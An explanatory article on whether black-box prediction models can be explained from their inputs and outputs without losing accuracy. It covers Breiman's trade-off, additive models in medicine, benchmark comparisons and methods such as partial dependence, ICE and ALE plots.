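# Can black-box models be explained without losing accuracy? Post-hoc explanation systems and their user studies

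## What does it mean to explain a model from its inputs and outputs?

A predictive model is a procedure, learned from past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will fall ill. Some are short enough to read, such as a list of five rules that anyone can follow to see where the answer came from. Others consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow them. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they also use the term for a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. With either kind, a person can still enter a case and see what comes out.

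A post-hoc explanation is a description of a model's behaviour, produced after training without changing the model. It may be a chart showing that predicted risk rises with blood sugar, or a sentence telling a loan applicant that their debt was the deciding factor in their score. Such explanations matter because many people believe that models people can understand predict less accurately than models they can't. If they are right, a hospital has to choose between a model its doctors can check and one that makes fewer mistakes. Explaining the more accurate model looks like a way to avoid that choice.

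### A model that scores diabetes risk

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) models the records of 332 members of the Pima, a Native American people. Of these, 109 had been diagnosed with diabetes. The model predicts the diagnosis from seven features, or input variables, including glucose concentration, blood pressure and the thickness of the skin over the triceps.

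The model was a random forest. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the features (is glucose above 130? is the patient over 40?) that ends in a prediction. A forest contains many such trees, each built with some randomness so that they differ, and counts each tree's prediction as a vote. The share of votes for diabetes can serve as a risk score between 0 and 1, and a clinic that needs a yes or a no picks a cut-off.

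Training is the step in which an algorithm fits the model to cases with known outcomes, the training data. A flexible model can memorise those cases, so analysts measure its performance on test data, cases that the algorithm never used. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random draw of the records, and the patients left out of that draw can serve as the tree's test data. On this test, the diabetes forest misclassified 22% of the patients, so its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, was 78%. Predicting that none of the 332 people had diabetes would have been 67% accurate.

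Accuracy can be misleadingly high when few people have the condition. In *Early risk detection of metabolic syndrome using sex-specific machine learning models*, a study of military personnel, four of six models reached an accuracy of 0.89 but found only 31% to 43% of the people who had the syndrome. Another common measure, the AUC (area under the ROC curve), does not depend on any one cut-off. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn person with the disease scores higher than a randomly drawn person without it. The Pima records include 109 people with diabetes and 223 without, which makes 24,307 possible pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the person with diabetes has the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

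The gap between training and test figures can be wide. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that later ones correct earlier ones, had an AUC of 0.999 on the training data and 0.722 on the test data. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability, rose from 0.780 to 0.875. A model is not expected to do better on new cases than on those it learned from, so the rise indicates how much chance affects such figures.

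Researchers who predict diabetes use both readable and unreadable models. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covers 110 models from 26 studies. Seventeen of the studies used logistic regression, 14 used random forests and 11 used neural networks.

### Breiman's trade-off

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, gave the best-known statement of the belief that accuracy and interpretability conflict. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He had once walked a room of Colorado judges through a large tree about delays in criminal trials. One branch singled out District N as slow, and on the way out a judge told another that this was no surprise. Nobody could walk judges through a hundred voting trees in the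 same way. Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods".

Breiman's comparison on ten data sets supports this more strongly on some than on others. In recognising letters of the alphabet, a forest cut the error of a single tree from 12.4% to 3.4%. On the Pima diabetes data set, which has 768 cases, it cut the error from 25.3% to 24.2%. On a problem like this, the readable tree is only about one percentage point less accurate than the forest.

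Later researchers usually cite the essay for the dilemma, but Breiman went on to reject the choice, arguing that a model should supply reliable information about how inputs relate to outcomes and need not be simple to do so. He demonstrated this with data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each patient. A logistic regression had a test error of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 appeared to be the important ones. With only those two variables, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting survival for everyone. A random forest had an error of 12.3%. Breiman then shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and counted how many more mistakes the forest made. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used either one alone had an error of only 14.3%. The shuffling test requires only the forest's inputs, its outputs and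 the true outcomes, so no one has to read the individual trees.

Breiman wanted to learn about hepatitis, though, while an explanation of a model describes the model. Goldstein and colleagues separate the two aims, noting that a pattern in a model's predictions matters to anyone who will act on them, whether or not the pattern also holds in nature. If a random forest has learned something false about diabetes, a correct explanation will include that error, which makes it useful to a developer looking for faults.

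One argument against the trade-off is that accurate models can be simple. Rudin (2025) makes this argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* for tables of noisy data, where the features do not fully determine the outcome, as in much of medicine. On most such data, Rudin argues, very small models do about as well as black boxes. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models of the time were linear formulas and trees that no algorithm had optimised as a whole. If small models do as well as black boxes on diabetes data, a clinic can use a readable model and has little need for post-hoc explanations.

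In *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) instead kept the complex model and questioned whether it has to stay unreadable.

### The argument of 2016

The three wrote for a workshop on human interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their field was visual analytics, the design of interactive graphics that help people reason about data. They conceded that a program that plays chess or recognises faces may not need interpreting, and that interpretation takes people time and is prone to error. They still saw three reasons to interpret models. First, a model can help people discover something about the data, such as a group of patients whose risk nobody had noticed. Second, when a model takes part in decisions about human beings, people want to know what it does and why before they trust it, and they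 need to know in order to hold anyone accountable. Third, developers want to find out where a model fails and how it differs from a competing model.

Whether a model is interpretable depends on the particular model, though researchers call whole classes of technique interpretable, such as rules, or uninterpretable, such as neural networks. Krause and colleagues asked how anyone would interpret a set of hundreds or thousands of rules, and pointed out that new visualisations had made some of the inner workings of neural networks visible.

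Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also argues that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, still found it necessary to build simpler descriptions of rule models that were supposed to be readable already. Readability depends on the reader as well as the model's length. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

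Krause and colleagues distinguished a model's structure from its representation. The structure is what training produced, such as the splits of a tree or the weights of a network. A representation is whatever people look at, such as a printed list, a diagram or a chart. Structures range from fully transparent to fully opaque, and representations vary in how interpretable they are. One model can have many representations, some of which require no access to its structure. For example, an analyst who can only submit patient data to the diabetes forest and collect scores can still plot predicted risk against glucose.

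If people can interpret a model from its input-output behaviour, regardless of what produces it, they can use a highly accurate model without giving up interpretability.

The example of the thousand rules proves that a supposedly readable class of models has unreadable members, but not that every unreadable model has a short, correct description. A list of ten rules keeps an advantage because the list is the model, so a reader who understands it has missed nothing. A chart of risk against glucose shows how the forest's prediction varies with only one of its seven variables, and how much the chart omits depends on the forest.

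Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar argument and were open about its limits. They wanted to separate the explanation from the model so that designers could use any model, swap it for a better one and suit the explanation to the user. But they granted that it may be impossible to describe a very complex model as a whole. Explanations of single predictions may also conflict, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different cases. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be the better choice where it is just as accurate.

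### Ways of probing and sources of cases

Krause and colleagues listed three ways to observe a model's behaviour. In the simplest, the analyst enters an item and reads the outcome. For example, the analyst might enter a 45-year-old with high glucose and normal blood pressure, read the score, then lower the glucose and read the score again. Each reading is exact but covers only one person.

An analyst can also examine how the model's score changes with a single feature, usually by plotting partial dependence. The analyst sets glucose to 100 in all 332 records, keeps the other features unchanged and averages the scores, then repeats this at 110, 120 and so on and plots the averages. The curve covers all the patients, but it can be flat when the scores of some rise and those of others fall. The remaining option is to relate many features to the outcome at once, for instance by sorting the high-scoring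 patients into groups with similar values. One group may score high because of glucose and another because of age and weight, a difference that a chart of one feature would not show.

Probing a model requires input cases, and Krause and colleagues named three sources that an analyst can combine: training data, held-out test data, and simulated data, meaning cases that a user makes up, such as a fictional patient. Training cases show what the model predicts for the people it learned from, and test cases show what it predicts for new people. Simulation was the least common source but, in their view, especially promising, because it lets a user ask about patients who aren't in any data set.

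It also needs the most care, because a model returns a score for any input, however unlike the training data. Partial dependence has the same problem because it puts altered values into real records. Goldstein and colleagues noticed this in the diabetes forest, where the strongest estimated effects of a thick skin fold were mainly in younger people, for whom the forest was extrapolating beyond the data. A chart of that region can describe the forest accurately and still be useless as a guide to patients.

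The three offered two of their own systems as evidence for the approach. Prospector lets a user change a patient's values and see how the predicted risk changes, and Class Signatures groups cases by the features behind strong predictions. Krause, Perer and Ng's *Interacting with Predictions* (2016) includes a case study of a team of data scientists who used Prospector to improve models of diabetes onset.

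Krause and colleagues wrote that they could not definitively refute the trade-off, though it might be a "false dichotomy", and they called the two systems "initial anecdotal evidence". They had not compared the accuracy of a black box with that of a readable model, or measured what users understood. They asked for more such systems, and for user studies that would better define interpretation and provide measures for comparing solutions.

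### What "without losing accuracy" covers

Lipton wrote that post-hoc interpretation lets people interpret opaque models "without sacrificing predictive performance". Readers can easily conclude from this that the model stays as accurate as it was, that the explanation is correct, and that people gain something from it.

Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs doesn't change its accuracy, because the explainer only feeds it cases and records its scores. The trees in the diabetes forest stay the same, so the forest misclassifies the same patients as before. No experiment is needed to establish this, because it holds for any explanation, even a page of random numbers. It is therefore no evidence that an explanation is good. Accuracy can also change once someone acts on the explanation. A developer who notices an odd curve and retrains the forest has a new model, whose accuracy may differ,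 and a doctor who overrules a score may make a better or worse decision than the model's.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists accuracy and fidelity as separate requirements. If *f* is the black box, *g* is a simple model that imitates it and *y* is the true outcome, then the accuracy of *f* is the share of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *y*, and the fidelity of *g* is the share for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

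An explanation's accuracy can differ widely from its agreement with the model. Suppose someone found a short rule that diagnosed all 332 Pima patients correctly. It would agree with the forest only on the 78% of patients whom the forest gets right, so it would misstate the forest's output for more than one patient in five. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. In Breiman's hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated and predicted about equally well, so an explanation based on variable 12 could match most outputs of a forest that relied on variable 17 and still name the wrong variable every time.

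Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an interface that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. A printout of every tree in a random forest is perfectly faithful to the model, but a doctor could not use it. A short sentence about glucose might be easy to understand but false. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) identifies whether people can predict what a model will do as the core question. An experimenter can test this directly by giving people explanations and then asking them to predict the model's output for a new patient. People who pass this test might still make no better decisions with the model's advice, so their decisions need to be tested separately.

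Claims that an explanation is faithful to the model or helps people therefore need evidence. Lipton asked researchers who offer post-hoc interpretations to set a clear objective and show that the interpretation achieves it. He also warned that tuning explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible but misleading ones. Two years later, the evidence about people was still thin. None of the works that Guidotti and colleagues surveyed reported a real experiment on how long a person needs to understand an explanation.

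## How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

Post-hoc explanation is meant to avoid the accuracy lost by using a readable model. In Breiman's comparison of single trees with forests, that loss ranged from about one percentage point on the diabetes data to nine on the letters data. The generalized additive model, which fits a separate curve to each feature and adds the curves up, is a stronger readable model than a single tree.

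### How additive models work

To score a patient, an additive model takes the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds the heights together. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the features, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are their curves and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. The left side is the log odds, which can take any value, so the sum never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

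In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. An average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. For an otherwise average patient aged 86, the age curve adds 0.35 to the log odds, which raises the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

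Older additive models used smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's feature, so the curve can have steps and sharp bends. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that jointly predict what the single curves miss, and adds a few of them to the sum as terms of the form *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), which an analyst can draw as heat maps. The pneumonia model, an early example of this design, had 46 features and included ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. In the pair term for age and cancer, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

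The pneumonia model's 56 charts describe it completely, as a short list of rules would. If a feature belongs to no pair, a given value of it adds the same amount to every patient's log odds, so its curve holds for every patient. A partial dependence curve shows an average, which can hide differences between patients.

An interpretable model can still be too large for a reader to take in. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features, and that model had 4,456 terms. They sorted the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's risk, rather than presenting them all. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. Like a post-hoc explanation, this view is partial, but each number in it is an exact component of the prediction.

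The additive form also limits what an EBM can express, because no term combines more than two features. If a drug harmed only patients who were old, had weak kidneys and took a second drug, an EBM could only approximate the pattern. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

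### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with logistic regression and two black boxes, a random forest and a boosting method called LogitBoost. The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, 4,352 of them in the test set. The readmission test set had 100,823. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
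| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. Each column comes from a single split of the data, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage on the pneumonia data, because medical experts had divided continuous features such as age into ranges for it. When the additive model was given the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression.

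The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project that aimed to decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one of the project's data sets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because a separate rule-learning system had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, since hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. But a model that used the pattern to send such patients home would have endangered them. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned.

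The 2015 model learned the same pattern but represented it in a single chart that a doctor can delete or redraw. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers had not noticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The later talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these conditions and suggests that the 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns as well.

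Measuring test accuracy could not have revealed the asthma error, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. Deleting the asthma curve might lower the model's AUC while making it safer. A partial dependence plot could have revealed the pattern in the neural network, but the researchers would then have had to retrain the network and check it again. In the additive model, they could correct the asthma curve without changing the others.

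### Faults in the data

In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), including Caruana and Rudin, looked for faults that arise when a data set has gaps. In the pneumonia data, heart rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients because clinicians had not recorded rates they considered normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, and the EBM filled that range with a flat stretch of curve that added 0.22 to the log odds. If a hospital later used the model with complete records, the model would overestimate the risk for patients with normal heart rates. An expert can repair this by lowering the flat stretch to the level that the model assigns to a recorded zero.

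Another fault came from filling in missing values with an average. The P/F ratio measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. Values near 1,000 are healthy and low values are dangerous. In a set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, because clinicians tend to skip the test when a patient's oxygen seems good. Whoever prepared the data gave these patients the mean of the others, about 323. The EBM's risk curve had a sharp dip at 323 because healthy untested patients greatly outnumbered sick patients whose true value was 323. The dip did little harm to the model's accuracy, but it would lead a doctor to underestimate the danger to the sick patients. Redrawing the curve cannot fix this, since both groups have the same recorded value. The solution is to give missing values their own code and retrain the model.

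Chen and colleagues also tried two more advanced ways of estimating missing values, using either a random forest or the most similar patients. Both gave the untested patients values well below 1,000, although most of these patients were probably healthy. This lowered the predicted risk of sick patients over a wide range of P/F ratios instead of at a single point, so it could do more harm than using the mean.

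A black box trained on the same records would probably make similar mistakes about heart rate. Chen and colleagues' results establish that a model can have such faults and still perform well on test data. Earlier users of the pneumonia data had not noticed the heart-rate problem in the raw records either. Chen and colleagues left open whether other methods of interpretation would find these faults, so their results do not establish that a developer needs an additive model to see them.

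### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Caruana and colleagues accepted that accuracy and readability often conflict, and presented their models as a way to achieve both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that when such features are sensibly prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

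Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. An algorithm called CORELS found them by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of one more rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Most older algorithms for trees and rules add conditions one at a time and never reconsider the whole, so they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS proved in under a minute that no other rule list scored better by this formula on data from Broward County, Florida. This is the overall optimisation that, in Rudin's view, the trees of Breiman's day lacked.

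In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain the model. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting them improved the predictions considerably. A readable model can thus become more accurate than a black box that nobody could debug, but a benchmark on fixed data won't measure that gain.

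These are selected cases, and Rudin worked on several of them. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may require a black box, but reports never having encountered such a task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites broader evidence from the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a large public collection of data sets. This is better evidence for a small loss of accuracy than for no loss, and a hospital may care about the remaining few per cent.

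### Why a simple model might be among the best

Rudin explains the frequent ties with what researchers call a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class *F* whose error is within ε of the error of the best model, *f*\*, where ε is the extra error that someone will tolerate. A finite data set usually cannot show which of many different models is right. If the Rashomon set is large and its members make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simple function, and that function will also be accurate.

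*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the volume of the set of models that are accurate enough, divided by the volume of the whole class. In a finite class, this is the share of models in the set, so if 50 of 10,000 possible small trees are accurate enough, the ratio is 0.005. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links the argument to noise in the data. In its experiments with decision trees and linear models on 19 data sets, the ratio fell as the models became more complex. The paper advises anyone who suspects noise in their data to expect simpler models to do well.

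The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a good simple model exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* proves that simpler models exist, but only under certain assumptions, and Rudin warns that they may be hard to find even when they exist. The argument is much weaker when there is little noise. For example, the shape of a printed letter almost determines which letter it is, and Breiman's single tree was much less accurate than the forest on that task. Setting the tolerance ε at one percentage point also means accepting a loss of up to that much accuracy, and a simple model inside the set may lose the full point.

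*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and argues that there is often no excuse for continuing to use black boxes, and that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. Its reason is that algorithms can now find the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one, for some kinds of model. Whether that set contains a readable model for a given task can only be determined from the data, so comparisons over many data sets are useful.

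### Gaps on current benchmarks

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models in 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This rules out the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box may still be somewhat more accurate on average.

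The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, the methods had no stable ranking, and the measured properties of a data set were little help in choosing one. The comparison included no black-box models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Algorithms that search for very small models took much longer to train.

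The most direct measure comes from *TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They chose 51 of 1,053 data sets to represent realistic prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rated 16 models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten of eleven comparisons. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. For each data set, they also calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each model's, then averaged the results for each model across the data sets.

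The table below shows each model as a combination of several tuned copies, except TabPFN-3, which needs no tuning. LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted trees, like XGBoost, and RealMLP is a neural network. The figures for 2026 come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard on 10 June.

| Model | Elo, 2025 | Average shortfall, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
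| TabPFN-3 | – | – | 1673 |
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% | 1513 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 7.6% | 1417 |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1171 |

The EBM does better than the random forest. Even with default settings, it had a rating of 1,202 in 2025, level with a tuned combination of forests. So a readable model is now, on average, at least as accurate as the kind of black box Breiman had in mind.

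The EBM is less accurate than boosted trees such as LightGBM, whose 240-point Elo lead in 2025 means that it would win on about four data sets in five. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so the shortfall is a better guide to how much accuracy a user would lose. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.850 on some data set and the average shortfalls applied there, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.872, and LightGBM about 0.860. On this rough calculation, the EBM's AUC is 0.01 below LightGBM's and 0.02 below that of the best method, which a user would have to identify by trying them all.

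Part of the gap depends on tuning. With default settings, LightGBM and the EBM had almost the same rating, 1,206 and 1,202. But the EBM's average shortfall was larger, at 16.0% against 13.3%, which suggests that when it lost, it tended to lose by more. The combined version of the EBM is harder to read because several models contribute to each prediction. A single tuned EBM had a rating of 1,236.

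The best black boxes have since moved further ahead. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of other tables. It takes a new table's training cases as input and predicts the new cases in a single pass. Its lead of 401 Elo points over the EBM implies that it would win on about ten of every eleven data sets. The 2025 and 2026 ratings are not directly comparable, since Elo depends on which models are included, but no readable model on the June leaderboard comes close to the top. Linear and logistic regression are rated 962, below even an untuned forest.

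In tests by AIMultiple, an industry research firm, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2% on data sets of up to 1,000 rows with only numerical features, compared with 93.7% for the best foundation model. On small data sets that also had categories, such as a person's occupation, its average was only 77.5%. These tests come from a single firm and deserve less weight than TabArena, but they suggest that the simplest readable models do worst on data that mixes numbers and categories.

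Some of TabArena's authors also developed RealMLP or an earlier TabPFN, which they disclose, and *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* says an evaluation by independent researchers would be preferable. The benchmark also covers only tasks where a random split of the rows gives a fair test, so it doesn't cover a hospital that trains a model on last year's patients and uses it on next year's. *Beyond IID* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks mostly contain tasks on which foundation models already excel, and introduces one that includes data ordered in time and data in groups. TabPFN-3's lead may therefore be smaller or larger in such a hospital than on TabArena's leaderboard.

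A clinic can easily measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients by using an interpretable model, which an average over 51 data sets cannot show. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring the improvement at each step. If a boosted model beats an EBM by a few thousandths of AUC, the clinic can use the EBM and read it directly. If a foundation model is several points ahead, it could prevent mistakes that the EBM would make, so the clinic has good reason to want explanations of a model it cannot read.

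## How do input-output explanation methods work?

Methods that explain a black box from its inputs and outputs differ in which cases they submit to the model, what they calculate from its scores and what they show the user. Researchers also compare them by the number of queries they need, where one query is one case submitted to the model. A random forest can process thousands of queries in seconds, but millions may take too long on a large neural network or cost too much on a service that charges for each prediction.

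### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot. For feature *j* and value *v*, the average prediction is

PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*)

where *f* is the model, *N* is the number of records and *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th record.

Perer illustrates the calculation in *Data-Driven Healthcare* with a table of eight patients, whose features include body mass index (BMI), glucose level and the number of earlier diabetes diagnoses. The analyst replaces every patient's BMI with 30, leaves the other values unchanged and runs the model on the altered records. The model predicts that one patient is healthy and seven are sick, so the partial dependence at a BMI of 30 is 7/8, or 0.875. Perer's example counts labels, but most analysts average risk scores, which preserve more detail. For example, if one patient's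 score rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the average would change but the patient's label would not.

A curve with *K* values along the axis takes *N* × *K* queries, where *N* is the number of records. For the 332 records in the Pima diabetes data and 50 values of glucose, it takes 16,600 queries. An analyst can also vary two features together and draw the result as a heat map, but a 50 by 50 grid would take 830,000 queries.

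Partial dependence plots can recover every curve in an additive model from its log odds alone, apart from each curve's vertical position. They become less reliable when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

### Individual conditional expectation

Suppose a model computes *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, and *x*₂ is +1 in half of the records and −1 in the other half. Setting *x*₁ to 3 in every record produces an output of 3 for half of them and −3 for the rest, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of *x*₁, so the partial dependence curve is flat. A reader would conclude that *x*₁ has no effect, although changing it changes every prediction.

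Goldstein and colleagues proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has a separate curve for each record. In the example above, half of the ICE curves slope upwards and half slope downwards. The plot takes no extra queries, because the partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves.

To test the idea, they fitted boosted trees to 1,000 simulated records. The outcome rose by 5 for each unit of *x*₂ when a third feature was zero or positive, and fell by 5 when that feature was negative. The partial dependence plot suggested that *x*₂ hardly mattered to the predictions, but the ICE plot showed one bundle of rising lines and another of falling lines.

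Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also drew centred plots. These subtract from each curve its value at a chosen point, usually the lowest value of the feature, so that all the curves start at zero. They drew one for a random forest that predicted house prices in districts of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the centred curves spread apart, differing by as much as 14% of the range of prices at the oldest ages. When the researchers coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they saw that the curves spread because the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts of larger homes and fall in districts of smaller ones.

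If the curves are all parallel, the model contains no interaction with that feature, and the partial dependence curve describes every record. A partial dependence plot alone cannot establish this, so an analyst who has already run the queries has good reason to draw the ICE curves. With thousands of records, however, the curves cover one another. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) therefore groups curves of similar shape and describes each group with a short rule. For a model of bicycle rentals, such a rule might separate weekends from weekdays.

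### Impossible cases and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence and ICE plots can both rely on predictions for cases unlike any in the training data, as with thick skin folds in the diabetes forest. This is common when features are correlated, meaning they tend to rise or fall together. Britton gives the example of health records that include children, where a curve for height requires scoring small children as if they were six feet tall. Those scores may be absurd, but they count as much in the average as any others.

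One way to avoid this is to average the model's predictions only for people who really are about six feet tall, and repeat this for other heights. But six-foot-tall people are mostly adults, so the resulting curve would combine the effect of height with the effect of age.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which uses only small changes to real records. The analyst divides the range of a feature into bins that each hold about the same number of records. For a person whose height falls between 120 and 125 cm, the analyst submits the record twice, once with the height set to 120 and once with 125, and subtracts the first score from the second. Averaging these differences within the bin gives the local effect of height there. Adding up the averages from the lowest bin to the highest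 gives a curve, which the analyst then shifts so that its mean is zero. In symbols, before the shift,

ALEⱼ(*v*) = Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) × Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ with *j* set to *z*ₖ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ with *j* set to *z*ₖ₋₁)]

where *z*ₖ₋₁ and *z*ₖ are the edges of bin *k*, the inner sum covers the *n*ₖ records in that bin, and the outer sum runs up to the bin that contains *v*.

The subtraction separates the effect of height from the effect of age. If a model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂², the difference in its output across a bin of *x*₁ is (*z*ₖ + *x*₂²) − (*z*ₖ₋₁ + *x*₂²), which equals *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ₋₁. The *x*₂² term cancels, however strongly *x*₂ is correlated with *x*₁.

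Apley used the same formula for a test in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ were nearly equal in every record. He generated 50 data sets of 200 records, added noise and trained a neural network on each. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Those curves correctly averaged the networks' outputs, but many of the outputs were for combinations that never occurred in the training data, such as a low *x*₁ with a high *x*₂.

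ALE also takes less computation because it needs only two queries per record, regardless of the number of bins. A glucose curve for the diabetes forest would take 664 queries instead of 16,600. Apley and Zhu timed both methods in *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in black box supervised learning models*, using a neural network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 17,393 records. With 500 points per curve, an ALE plot took less than a second and a partial dependence plot about 25 seconds. For a pair of features, partial dependence took about eight minutes even on a coarser grid.

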